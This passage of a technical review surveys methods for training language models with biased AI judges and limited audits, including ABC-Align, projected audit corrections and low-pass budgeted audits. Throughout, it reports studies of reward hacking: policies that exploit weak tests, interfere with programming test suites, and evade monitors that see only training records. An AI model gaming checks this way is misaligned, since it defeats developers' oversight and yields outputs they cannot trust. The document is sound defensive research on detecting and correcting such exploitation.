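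The table uses S = 1 and ignores the small error from having a finite number of pseudo-labels.

| Bias B | Labels per batch n | Best weight a* | Error at a* | Error at a = 1 | Error at a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25 | 0.06 | 0.0024 | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

With 25 labels per batch and a bias of 0.2, the squared bias equals the noise variance, so the best weight on the true labels is 0.5. If the bias is only 0.05, the best weight is about 0.06, because fully correcting such a small bias would add more error from noise than it removes. With 100 labels per batch and a bias of 0.2, the true labels are less noisy and the best weight is 0.8.

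The column for a = 1 shows the *variance floor* of unbiased methods. Their error can't fall below S/n, however many pseudo-labels they use, because only true labels measure the part of the true gradient that pseudo-labels don't predict. Frankel and colleagues cite a related 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. Allowing some bias avoids the floor, and when B is 0.05 it reduces the error from 0.04 to 0.0024.

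#### Bias lasts longer than noise

The formula minimizes the error of a single step, but noise partly averages out over many steps and bias doesn't. If the policy barely changes over 100 steps, each with 25 fresh labels, averaging the updates makes the variance of the noise 100 times smaller and leaves the bias the same. With the numbers in the second row of the table, the best weight for the 100 steps together would be 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0004), or 0.99, instead of 0.5.

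The single-step formula therefore probably gives true labels too little weight in a long run with fresh checks. It is easier to defend when training keeps reusing a small labelled set, because the noise from having so few labels never fully averages out.

Frankel and colleagues propose an extension that estimates the bias with a running average of P − T and subtracts (1 − a) times that average from each update. They prove that the remaining bias tends towards zero under certain conditions on the step sizes and gradients, but report no experiments with the extension.

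### Estimating the bias from small batches

ABC-Align estimates B² by splitting the labelled batch into two halves, measuring the gap between P and T in each, and taking the dot product of the two results. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it averages out of the product. Squaring the measured gap would overestimate B², because noise also adds to the gap. In GRPO training, the method puts this estimate into the formula at every step, along with similar estimates of the variances and the covariance.

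The estimate is right on average, but a single batch can be far off. For a one-dimensional gradient with a true gap of 0.2, a standard deviation of 1 per item, and 24 labelled items, the two halves give gaps with opposite signs about 37 per cent of the time. The product is then negative, so ABC-Align replaces it with zero. The weight *a* is then also zero, and the true labels don't count in that update. Real gradients have many dimensions, which should make such mistakes less common.

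For reward models and DPO, a controller adjusts both weights gradually, starting from true labels alone. PP-SSL tunes its weight by reducing the squared length of the update, which works when a is fixed at 1. When a can vary, a bias that points against the true gradient also shortens the update, so a shorter update could result from added bias rather than reduced noise. Frankel and colleagues subtract a term that corrects for this, again using two half-batches. In their experiments, they also smooth the term over roughly 20 steps, which makes the weights steadier but slower to react.

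ABC-Align requires modestly more computation. With the DPO batches of 8 labelled and 32 unlabelled pairs, it processes the equivalent of 48 pairs per step instead of 40.

### Results with reward models, DPO and GRPO

The baselines in all three settings are training on true labels alone, pooling true labels and pseudo-labels without a correction, and PP-SSL.

#### Reward models

Frankel and colleagues trained only the scoring layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on a dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs. Between 1 and 10 per cent of the pairs, or roughly 780 to 7,800, kept their true labels. For the rest, they made pseudo-labels by flipping 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the true labels.

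ABC-Align did best in all nine combinations. With 1 per cent true labels and 20 per cent flips, it ranked 77 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 70 per cent for PP-SSL and 64 per cent for true labels alone. With 5 per cent true labels and 10 per cent flips, it beat PP-SSL by 2.2 points on RewardBench, a separate test of reward models.

Frankel and colleagues call the flipped labels unbiased because the flips are symmetric. But the bias B isn't zero, since flipping 20 per cent of labels lowers the average target for the better answer from 1 to 0.8. This bias is mild because it mostly makes the reward model less confident and leaves the better answer ahead.

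A second test used other models as judges. Their disagreements with people clustered around features such as length and formatting. In this test, 5 per cent of pairs had true labels. The last four columns give accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Judge | Agreement with people | True labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
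| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Random scoring layer | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

ABC-Align's five-point lead over PP-SSL in the last row is hard to explain. When pseudo-labels are no better than chance, ABC-Align should shift almost all its weight to the true labels and do about as well as PP-SSL. Frankel and colleagues say it does shift its weight this way, but that would only explain a tie. The random labels may have reduced overfitting by discouraging extreme scores, or the lead may be partly due to chance.

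#### DPO and GRPO

In the DPO experiment, the researchers trained all the parameters of Llama-3.2-3B on about 60,000 preference pairs, with 10 per cent of the pseudo-labels flipped. With true labels for 5 per cent of the pairs, about 2,900, ABC-Align ranked 72 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 69 per cent for PP-SSL, 67 for pooling and 64 for true labels alone. With true labels for 30 per cent, the scores were 75, 72, 70 and 68, in the same order. This test measures how the policy ranks existing answers, so it wouldn't detect a decline in the quality of the answers the policy writes.

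The GRPO experiment trained the same model on school mathematics, with eight answers per question. An answer check scored the labelled questions, and a noisy reward model scored every question. ABC-Align reached 72.1 per cent accuracy with 5 per cent of the questions labelled and 75.2 per cent with 30 per cent labelled. PP-SSL's accuracy was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower.

ABC-Align standardizes the true rewards and the reward model's scores separately and applies the weights afterwards, so standardization can't cancel the weights. But if all eight answers to a labelled question are wrong, every true advantage is zero. Any difference between the reward model's scores for those answers then counts as bias, even if it gives useful partial credit.

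#### How the weights moved

Frankel and colleagues show how the weights change during a run only for a small simulation, in which they trained a linear reward model with 20 inputs on 50 true labels and 5,000 pseudo-labels. Over 2,000 steps, the weights moved towards their calculated best values, and true labels got more weight in runs with a more biased judge. But the judge's errors stayed the same throughout each run.

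A comparison with constant weights suggests that most of the gain comes from allowing a to be below 1, not from changing it during training. In the reward-model experiment with 5 per cent true labels and 10 per cent flips, the best constant setting, about a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, reached 69 per cent accuracy, while the adaptive version reached about 68 per cent. For PP-SSL, the best constant setting reached 67 per cent and the adaptive version reached 64 per cent. ABC-Align's controller saves a developer from searching for a good constant, but this experiment gives no evidence that a changing weight is better than a well-chosen fixed one.

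### What the formula does about exploitation

If the policy drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates, B should grow, and the formula then puts more weight on the true labels. The table shows this for S = 1 and n = 25.

| Bias B | Best weight a* | Bias left in the update, (1 − a*) × B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.047 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.060 |
| 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.038 |

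As B grows, the remaining bias rises until B² equals S/n and then shrinks, so a large exploit gets a strong correction. With ideal weights, the remaining bias never exceeds half of √(S/n), which is 0.1 here and would be 0.05 with 100 labels per batch.

While a trick for exploiting the reward model is rare, it contributes little to the estimated bias B, so the weight a on true labels stays low and nearly all of the trick's advantage remains in the update. Training can then make the trick more common for many steps before the weight rises. An unbiased correction would cancel the trick's advantage on average from the start, though with more noise. A developer worried about exploitation could set a minimum value for a, but Frankel and colleagues don't test one.

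The measured bias can also fall after the policy has fully learned an exploit. Suppose the policy gives an empty answer every time, and the reward model gives all eight answers in a group the same high score. All the advantages are then zero under both the true rewards and the learned scores, so T, P and the estimated bias are zero too. B measures only how far the two signals disagree about the next update, so a developer would still need to track the policy's true accuracy to see how much damage earlier updates have done.

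None of the experiments tests whether the weight on true labels rises soon enough. The simulation, the reward-model runs and the DPO runs use fixed sets of outputs, so no policy can learn to write answers that the judge overrates. The GRPO policy could have learned to, but Frankel and colleagues report only its final accuracy, not the weight on true labels or the gap between learned and true scores during training.

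The closest evidence comes from *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), which trained policies on the scores of a frozen model that favoured short answers. Each of four runs subtracted a different fraction of a length correction that was estimated before training and then held fixed. Answers became 35 per cent shorter with no correction and 34 per cent longer with the full correction. The two intermediate settings changed length by −4 and +13 per cent. Answer length moved in the direction of whatever length preference remained in the reward, which is a good reason to keep measuring bias on the policy's current answers, as ABC-Align does. These results don't show that ABC-Align's estimates are accurate enough to stop the drift.

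### What the guarantees cover

Frankel and colleagues prove two main results about training. The first bounds the controller's *regret*, which is its total error minus that of the best constant pair of weights chosen with hindsight. Regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

The best constant pair can be a poor standard when the bias changes, as it would during exploitation. Suppose B is 0.05 for the first half of a run and 0.6 for the second, with S/n at 0.04 throughout. The best constant a is about 0.82. Its error is more than 11 times the minimum possible in the first half and about 7 per cent above the minimum in the second. A controller could therefore satisfy the guarantee and still do much worse than one that closely tracked changes in the bias.

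Frankel and colleagues say this problem is why they didn't use the controller with GRPO, where the policy's outputs change at every step. The regret guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the GRPO experiment.

The second result bounds how close training gets to a point where the true gradient is zero. It allows any sequence of weights, provided each pair is set before the current batch is drawn. The GRPO version breaks this condition because it calculates the weights from the batch it trains on. Using the previous batch would fix that, but the weights would be one step behind. The proof also assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, which holds for stored preference pairs but not for a policy's changing outputs. Even where the bound applies, it includes the bias left by any a below 1, so training may settle near the right solution without reaching it.

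Both results also depend on labelled and unlabelled items coming from the same distribution. If a developer checks the most suspicious outputs instead of a random sample, Q − P no longer averages to zero, and b introduces a bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) handles such differences by reweighting. In the simplest form, a type of output that is half as common among the labelled items as among the unlabelled ones counts double. Reweighting can't help with types of output that the developer never checks.

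## Audits: which outputs to check in full, and what a caught error should cost

ABC-Align checks a random sample of outputs because it needs a fair estimate of the bias. A developer who mainly wants to stop exploitation can instead choose which outputs to check and how heavily to penalize the errors found. Most experiments on these two choices use a weak test instead of a trained reward model. Wrong outputs that pass the test are called *accepted errors*, and audits run a complete check only on accepted outputs.

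### How reward can rise while correctness falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin assume that the weak test never rejects a correct output. The share of correct outputs is then

correct = p × (1 − q)

where p is the share of outputs that the test accepts and q is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Suppose training raises acceptance from 50 to 60 per cent while the wrong share grows from 20 to 40 per cent. Correct outputs fall from 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent, to 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. The average reward, which equals the acceptance rate, has gone up by ten points.

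For small changes, correctness falls when

p × (increase in q) > (1 − q) × (increase in p)

At the example's starting point, one more point of acceptance adds 0.8 points of correct outputs, and one more point of wrong share removes 0.5. Correctness therefore falls only if the wrong share grows more than 1.6 times as fast as acceptance, so a slower rise in the wrong share can accompany real progress.

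The weak test rewards correct outputs and accepted errors equally, so whichever is more common gets more reinforcement in total. In the simplest model, a policy has one prompt and three possible outputs: a correct one, an accepted error and a rejected one. The logarithm of the ratio of errors to correct outputs then changes at the rate

(1 − p) × (probability of the error − probability of the correct output)

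If the error has a probability of 30 per cent and the correct output 20 per cent, the gap between them widens, and it also widens if the probabilities are swapped.

Real policies are more complicated because all their outputs depend on the same parameters. An update that favours correct outputs over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more. Moya and colleagues simulated such policies, starting each with an acceptance rate of two-thirds. Correctness improved along with reward when the wrong share started at 10 per cent and fell throughout when it started at 50 per cent. At 30 per cent, correctness rose at first and then fell. Changing only the features of the rejected outputs could make the decline start earlier or prevent it, so the initial wrong share doesn't determine the outcome on its own.

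### What the training record can't reveal

A developer might hope to find accepted errors by studying the run more closely. Moya and colleagues prove that this can't work in general. Their argument has three premises:

- The weak test accepts every correct output.
- The training record contains prompts, outputs, verdicts and anything calculated from them, including gradients, but no other information about correctness.
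- Any division of the accepted outputs into right and wrong ones is possible.

Suppose two runs have the same starting policy, weak test and random choices, but all accepted outputs are correct in the first run and some are wrong in the second. Nothing in the training procedure depends on this difference, so both runs produce the same outputs, verdicts and updates at every step. A monitor that reads only this record must raise an alarm in both runs or in neither. Its chance of detecting real errors therefore equals its chance of a false alarm, however long the record grows.

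Suppose the weak test accepts both long and short answers in two runs with identical records, but only the long answers are right in the first run and only the short ones in the second. An update that makes short answers rarer without reducing the long ones improves the first policy and damages the second. Any automatic controller that relies on the records makes the same update in both runs, so even if it knows that errors exist, it can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct outputs.

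The same limit applies to a KL penalty. If the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is K nats, the two models' probabilities of an accepted error differ by at most √(K/2). At K = 0.02, that is at most ten percentage points in either direction.

The third premise is strong, because anyone who understands the task can usually rule out some possibilities, such as an empty program being a correct solution. A monitor with that knowledge may work well, and Moya and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Their result means that any success must come from information beyond the weak test's verdicts. An audit supplies such information, because each complete check rules out every division of outputs into right and wrong that contradicts its result.

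### A correction that leaves acceptance unchanged

The most direct way to use audits is to estimate which change in the parameters would make accepted errors more common, and then move the other way. The trouble is that this step can also make correct outputs rarer. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the step that would change the acceptance rate. Their *projected audit correction* is

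correction = −λ × (h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) × g)

Here g is the gradient of the acceptance rate, h is the gradient of the accepted-error rate, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Every accepted output is either correct or wrong, so if the correction reduces accepted errors without changing total acceptance, accepted correct outputs must increase by the same amount.

A made-up policy with two parameters shows the difference. Let g = (3, 0), h = (1, 1) and λ = 4. The table gives the rates of change under the full update, which adds the correction to ordinary training.

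| Update | Accepted errors | Correct outputs | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test alone | +3 | +6 | +9 |
| With the audit correction, unprojected | −5 | +2 | −3 |
| With the projected correction | −1 | +10 | +9 |

The projected correction removes errors more slowly, but correct outputs increase much faster. In this example, if λ were below 3, the correction would be too weak to stop accepted errors from increasing.

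Besides sufficient strength, the guarantee requires that the audits cover the accepted errors the policy produces and that h not point in exactly the same direction as g, because the projection would then remove the whole correction. If these conditions hold throughout a run, the influence of the initial wrong share fades exponentially. The remaining wrong share is at most D / (4λκ), where D is the strongest push towards errors and κ measures how effectively the correction opposes them.

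A developer can cover every kind of error without checking every output by auditing each accepted output with probability ρ. Dividing each caught error's contribution by ρ makes the estimate of h correct on average, though the estimate is noisy when ρ is small.

#### A language model that copies a hint

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace six digits according to given rules and write a 12-digit answer. The weak test covered only the last two digits, so the model could pass by copying the partly wrong hint mentioned earlier. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. Each run lasted 20 rounds of 16 outputs. The table gives averages over five runs.

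| Training | Share of accepted outputs audited | Accepted (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5 | 30.5 |
| GRPO on the weak test | 0 | 99.4 | 2.2 |
| GRPO with the projected correction | All | 98.9 | 97.2 |
| GRPO with the projected correction | One quarter | 99.5 | 95.2 |
| GRPO with the unprojected correction | All | 99.7 | 98.4 |
| GRPO with the unprojected correction | One quarter | 99.5 | 96.1 |

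Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs reduced the average number of audits per run from 292.6 to 72.0 and lowered accuracy by two points. The projection sped up learning but didn't improve the final result. After five rounds of full auditing, the version with the projection had reached 85.0 per cent correct on a separate set of prompts, compared with 65.6 per cent for the version without it.

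This was a favourable test. The errors were mostly of one kind, which the researchers had taught the policy, and correct answers were already common enough to reinforce. The correction was also large, with a length at least equal to that of the ordinary update, and it still applied when every output in a batch passed and GRPO had no learning signal.

### Where an uncaught error gains most

The projected correction leaves the weak reward in place and adds a separate step. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead change the rewards of the errors that audits catch and leave the policy update to GRPO. They study how to allocate a fixed number of complete checks when a policy is already exploiting a weak test.

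In a group of K outputs of which k pass the weak test, each accepted output gets the advantage

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k))

The formula assumes that all failing outputs get the same reward and that the standard deviation uses K − 1. With 16 outputs, a passing output's advantage is 3.75 if it is the only one that passes and 0.56 if twelve pass. GRPO therefore reinforces rare errors more strongly, as it does rare successes.

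A check is worth more in a group with few accepted outputs. Twelve checks can cover one group with twelve accepted outputs or twelve groups with one each. If all these outputs are errors, the checks catch errors with a total advantage of 6.7 in the first case and 45 in the second. A group with few accepted outputs also probably comes from a hard question, where an accepted output is more likely to be an exploit.

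Li and colleagues call their method *low-pass budgeted audits*. At each training step it works as follows:

1. The weak test scores every output, and the method counts the passes in each group.
2. The audit budget is a fixed fraction of all the passes in the batch.
3. The method sorts the groups by number of passes, lowest first, leaving out groups with none.
4. It audits every accepted output in each group, in that order, for as long as whole groups fit in the budget.
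5. It audits the next group with a probability that brings the expected cost exactly to the budget.
6. Each caught error gets a penalty, and GRPO calculates the advantages from the revised rewards.

Since the budget is a fraction of the passes, spending falls when exploitation falls, provided that correct outputs don't replace all the errors.

### Why the failure reward is too mild

Let a be the reward for passing the weak test and b the reward for failing it. Li and colleagues give a caught error the reward 2b − a, which is as far below b as a is above it, and call this the *reflected penalty*. They use it instead of b, even though b seems natural for an output that the complete check has shown to be a failure.

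In the programming experiments, a was 3.5 and b was 0.5, so the reflected penalty was −2.5. The table applies different rewards to a group of 16 with four accepted errors and twelve failures.

| Reward for each of the four errors | Advantage of each error | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (not caught) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 2.0 (partial penalty) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 (failure reward, b) | 0 | 0 |
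| −2.5 (reflected penalty, 2b − a) | −1.68 | +0.56 |

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the partial penalty, just as it cancels a small mixing weight. The failure reward makes all 16 rewards equal, so the group has no effect on the policy. Only a reward below b pushes the policy away from the error.

With this division, any reward below b gives nearly the same advantages in such a group, and a penalty of −0.25 also stopped exploitation in one run. Without the division, 2b − a is the only fixed reward that exactly reverses the push. The size of the penalty also matters in mixed groups. If four of the failures were correct outputs instead, each caught error would get an advantage of −0.56 with the failure reward and −1.37 with the reflected penalty.

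The distinction matters because most exploits escape a limited audit. The next table shows a made-up batch of five groups of 16 outputs each. All 24 accepted outputs are errors, and the budget allows checks on eight of them, or a third.

| Passes in the group | Advantage of each error | Total for the group | Chance of an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 5.12 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.02 | 6.05 | 1 |
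| 6 | 1.25 | 7.50 | 1/3 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 6.71 | 0 |

Without audits, the errors have a total advantage of +29.1. The audits cover 17.4 of this on average. The failure reward removes the covered part and leaves +11.7, so training still makes the errors more common. The reflected penalty subtracts twice the covered part, which leaves −5.7. Auditing each group with probability one-third also uses eight checks on average, but it covers only a third of the total and leaves +9.7 even with the reflected penalty.

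In this simple case, audits with the reflected penalty succeed if they cover more than half of the errors' total advantage. With the failure reward, even full coverage only brings that total to zero.

Li and colleagues prove that auditing the groups with the fewest passes first minimizes the total if a check is worth no more in a group with many passes than in a group with few. They compare only methods that audit whole groups, choose them by number of passes, and use one fixed penalty.

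### Results with the same budget and penalty

The main experiments trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on programming problems where the policy could pass the weak test by interfering with it. Each problem's real test suite was the complete check. About a quarter of the outputs were already accepted errors when the audits began, and training continued for 40 steps. Every audited run in the table used the reflected penalty and an audit budget of a third of the passes. Where the table gives three figures, each comes from a separate run.

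| Outputs audited | Accepted errors in the last ten steps (%) | Complete checks used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 0 |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0.08; 0.00; 0.16 | 1,385; 1,314; 1,359 |
| Groups in random order | 36.3; 51.7; 45.0 | 2,451; 2,714; 2,561 |
| Single outputs at random | 45.6; 49.9; 55.8 | about 2,650 on average |

Checking the lowest-pass groups first ended exploitation within about ten steps. In the first five steps, 55 to 63 per cent of these checks caught an error, compared with 44 to 46 per cent for random group order. The random methods used almost twice as many checks because exploitation continued and the budget grew with the number of passes.

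On new problems, accepted errors made up 49 to 62 per cent of outputs after random-order audits and at most 0.3 per cent after low-pass audits. The share of correct outputs was about the same under both methods. By the end of training with random-order audits, 84 to 95 per cent of outputs included an attempt to interfere with the test, including nearly all the correct ones. These attempts apparently changed the verdict mainly on problems that the policy had failed to solve.

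Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on an arithmetic task with a similar weakness, using a budget of 28 per cent. Accepted errors ended at 0.08 per cent with low-pass audits and at 50 per cent with random group order. Here accuracy on new problems also differed, by 5.3 points, though they ran each method only once.

The penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. In the programming task, auditing the eight lowest-pass groups at each step left accepted errors at 46 per cent when caught errors received only the failure reward, slightly worse than the 42 per cent from auditing eight random groups. With the reflected penalty, auditing the lowest-pass groups reduced accepted errors to 0.04 per cent.

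Even auditing every accepted output didn't reliably make up for a mild penalty. In three runs that did this and gave caught errors the failure reward, accepted errors ended at 21, 1 and 8 per cent. Complete checks can't catch a correct solution that also interferes with the test, so these solutions keep their full reward and help reinforce the interference. The reflected penalty eliminated accepted errors in all three matching runs, and almost no outputs still contained attempts to interfere with the test.

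#### The projected correction on the same task

Li and colleagues also tried the projected audit correction on the arithmetic task. The original version ruined the policy within one step, so they adapted it to their optimizer. Accepted errors still rose to 65 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the unprojected version. They point out that the weak reward keeps reinforcing errors in this method, and the projection prevents the correction from directly opposing that reward.

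The result is much worse than in the digit task, where both versions worked. It comes from a single run of an adapted method, so it doesn't refute the original theory. But together the two studies give little reason to prefer the projection, which didn't improve the final result even in the favourable case.

### How small the budget can be

In the programming task, low-pass audits failed with a budget of 10 per cent of the passes and worked with 20 per cent. Accepted errors ended at 40 and 45 per cent in the two runs with the smaller budget, and at 0.1 and 0.3 per cent in the two with the larger one. The minimum workable budget was therefore between 10 and 20 per cent, at least for this penalty and starting policy.

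A stronger correction lowers the minimum audit budget. When Li and colleagues multiplied the change that each audit made to the advantages by 3.1, a 10 per cent budget was enough, and the run needed 456 complete checks, a third as many as the main method used. In the simple all-error case, this multiplier reduces the share of the total advantage that audits must cover from a half to about a sixth.

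Making the penalty itself larger worked less well. At the 10 per cent budget, lowering the reward for a caught error from −2.5 to −11.5 held exploitation down for about 15 steps before it returned. In a group of 16, standardization limits every advantage to between −3.75 and +3.75, so a harsher penalty soon has no further effect. Multiplying the advantages after standardization avoids this limit.

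Starting audits late probably raises the minimum. The successful runs at 20 per cent began at step 80 of an unaudited run. In a pilot that began at step 120 with the same budget, accepted errors still made up 31 per cent of outputs at the end. If exploitation spreads until most outputs in a group pass, the groups with the fewest passes no longer contain a large share of the errors. In the runs with the failure reward, the share of errors in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to over 80 per cent.

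At the extreme, when all 16 outputs are accepted errors, the penalties cancel out and an audit changes nothing. A policy can approach this point quickly. When Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted answers that were only close to correct, it was passing nearly every wrong answer by about step 50.

#### Testing a budget before the run

A developer can estimate in advance whether a budget is large enough. Li and colleagues took about 1,000 prompts at the starting checkpoint, applied each audit method to the outputs, and calculated the errors' total advantage. They predicted that exploitation would stop if the total was negative and continue if it was positive. The prediction was right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they recorded it beforehand. The test itself requires complete checks on the panel's accepted outputs.

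The sign of the total was more useful than its size. In the pilot from step 120, a more elaborate rule that audited parts of groups achieved a more negative total than the low-pass method, but ended with 48 per cent accepted errors, compared with 31 per cent. Noise may be part of the reason, because when audits cover only part of a group, it is random which of several similar errors gets the penalty. The researchers couldn't confirm that this caused the worse result.

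### Corrections that are right on average

Low-pass audits are biased, since they leave errors in high-pass groups alone. The usual unbiased alternative is *inverse-probability weighting*, which applies the division by ρ described above to the reward of each caught error:

reward of a caught error = a + (c − a) / ρ

where c is the intended penalty. In the arithmetic task a was 1.2, c was −0.8 and ρ was 0.28, so a caught error got −5.94. Its expected reward was −0.8, the same as if every output had been audited.

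Dividing by the standard deviation breaks this guarantee. Suppose a group of eight has four accepted errors and four failures, and the audits catch one error. Its reward of −5.94 dominates the standard deviation. The caught error gets an advantage of −2.42, but the three uncaught errors still get +0.59 each. Averaged over all possible audits, the four errors have a combined advantage of about +0.13, compared with −3.74 under a full audit and +3.74 with no audit. The weighting therefore removes the reward for exploiting the test but hardly discourages it. In a single training run with this division, accepted errors ended at 19 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent without it.

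Another method, by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, avoids the problem by correcting the advantages after standardization:

corrected advantage = weak advantage + (full-audit advantage − weak advantage) / ρ

The formula applies only to audited groups, and the others keep their weak advantages. In the same group of eight, each error has an advantage of +0.94 without an audit and −0.94 after a full one. With ρ at 0.28, its corrected advantage is −5.75 if the group is audited and +0.94 if not. Its expected value is −0.94, but any single update can be far from that.

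Li and colleagues compared both unbiased methods with low-pass audits on the arithmetic task, using inverse-probability weighting without the standard deviation. They ran each method three times. A positive number in the table means low-pass audits led to higher accuracy on new problems.

| Compared with | Accuracy lead of low-pass audits (points) |
|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | +6.1; +11.8; +7.3 |
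| Group-level advantage correction | +8.0; +11.5; +10.0 |
| Auditing every accepted output | −2.1; 0.0; +2.2 |

All the methods reduced accepted errors to about 2 per cent or less, so a failure to stop exploitation does not fully explain the accuracy gap. The group-level correction's average update does not explain it either, because it is the same as the full audit's, and the full audit did about as well as low-pass audits. Low-pass audits used 28 per cent as many checks as the full audit.

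The remaining explanation is noise and the way the audits were distributed. When the researchers gave groups with fewer passes a higher chance of an audit and adjusted the correction to match, its accuracy rose by 6.8 points and came within 1.2 points of the low-pass method. That was one run, and choosing the probabilities took 5,250 complete checks beforehand, which the training budget didn't include. The result supports ABC-Align's case for accepting some bias to reduce noise, although low-pass audits do this by choosing which outputs to check, not by adjusting a weight.

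Noise didn't always reduce accuracy. In the programming task, the group-level correction was about as accurate as low-pass audits. But accuracy on that task barely changed even when exploitation was widespread, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Choosing audits more selectively may also reduce the number of checks needed. Li and colleagues matched low-pass audits with 648 checks instead of 1,403 by using the true labels to choose the groups where an audit would change the advantages most. A developer doesn't have those labels in advance, but a good estimate of them, like the one CARE makes when choosing questions, might achieve some of the same reduction.

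### Untested conditions

The evidence for low-pass audits comes from two tasks, models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and runs of 40 steps. Exploitation might return in a longer run, as it did with the harsher penalty at a 10 per cent budget. All the runs began after exploitation had appeared. Starting audits from the first step could prevent exploitation with fewer checks, but audits catch little when the policy has few accepted errors.

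The complete check was also reliable and took few resources to run in these experiments. If a check missed some kinds of error, the policy could exploit them, and the reflected penalty would push it away from every other kind. False rejections would also do harm. If the complete check wrongly rejects a correct output that was the only one in its group of 16 to pass, the output's advantage changes from +3.75 to −3.75, whereas the failure reward would have reduced it only to zero. A developer with an unreliable complete check may therefore prefer a milder penalty and more audits.

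### Audits of a trained critic

A learned reward model's uncertainty can help determine which outputs to check. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained policies to suggest improvements to machine-learning programs. Testing a suggestion means writing the new program, training it and measuring its performance. To avoid most of this work, they trained a language model as a *critic*, using the results of earlier tests, to predict whether a suggestion will help.

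The critic judges each suggestion 16 times. If at least 13 judgements agree, the majority verdict sets the reward. Otherwise, the suggestion gets a real test. Only 36 per cent of the suggestions needed one, so a budget of 10,000 tests lasted about 110 training steps instead of 40. The average benchmark score of a 9-billion-parameter policy was 25.2, compared with 19.6 when every suggestion was tested. For a 35-billion-parameter policy, the scores were 24.6 and 19.3. These comparisons hold the number of real tests constant but don't count the critic's computing time.

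On a fixed set of suggestions, this threshold sent about 30 per cent to a real test and caught about 70 per cent of the critic's errors. It missed the errors the critic was confident about. If the critic is wrong about a third of all suggestions, roughly its error rate on whether a suggestion helps, then about one in seven of the untested verdicts is wrong. A policy that learned to write suggestions the critic confidently overrates would get full reward for them and never trigger a test.

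This doesn't seem to have happened quickly. In a separate experiment, Bai and colleagues trained the larger policy on the critic's verdicts alone for up to 160 steps, and its performance on two selected tasks generally kept improving. Still, a rule that never tests confident verdicts violates the coverage condition for the projected correction, which requires every accepted output to have some chance of an audit. Testing a small random share of the confident verdicts would satisfy that condition.

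The low-pass rule suggests also prioritizing suggestions that the critic confidently approves when it approves only one or two in a group. GRPO reinforces those most strongly, so a mistake there does the most damage. Combining the rule with the critic's uncertainty is untested, and it would need adjusting for reward models that give graded scores, because their outputs have no pass count to sort by. For those models, a developer could rank outputs by their advantage and check the highest first.
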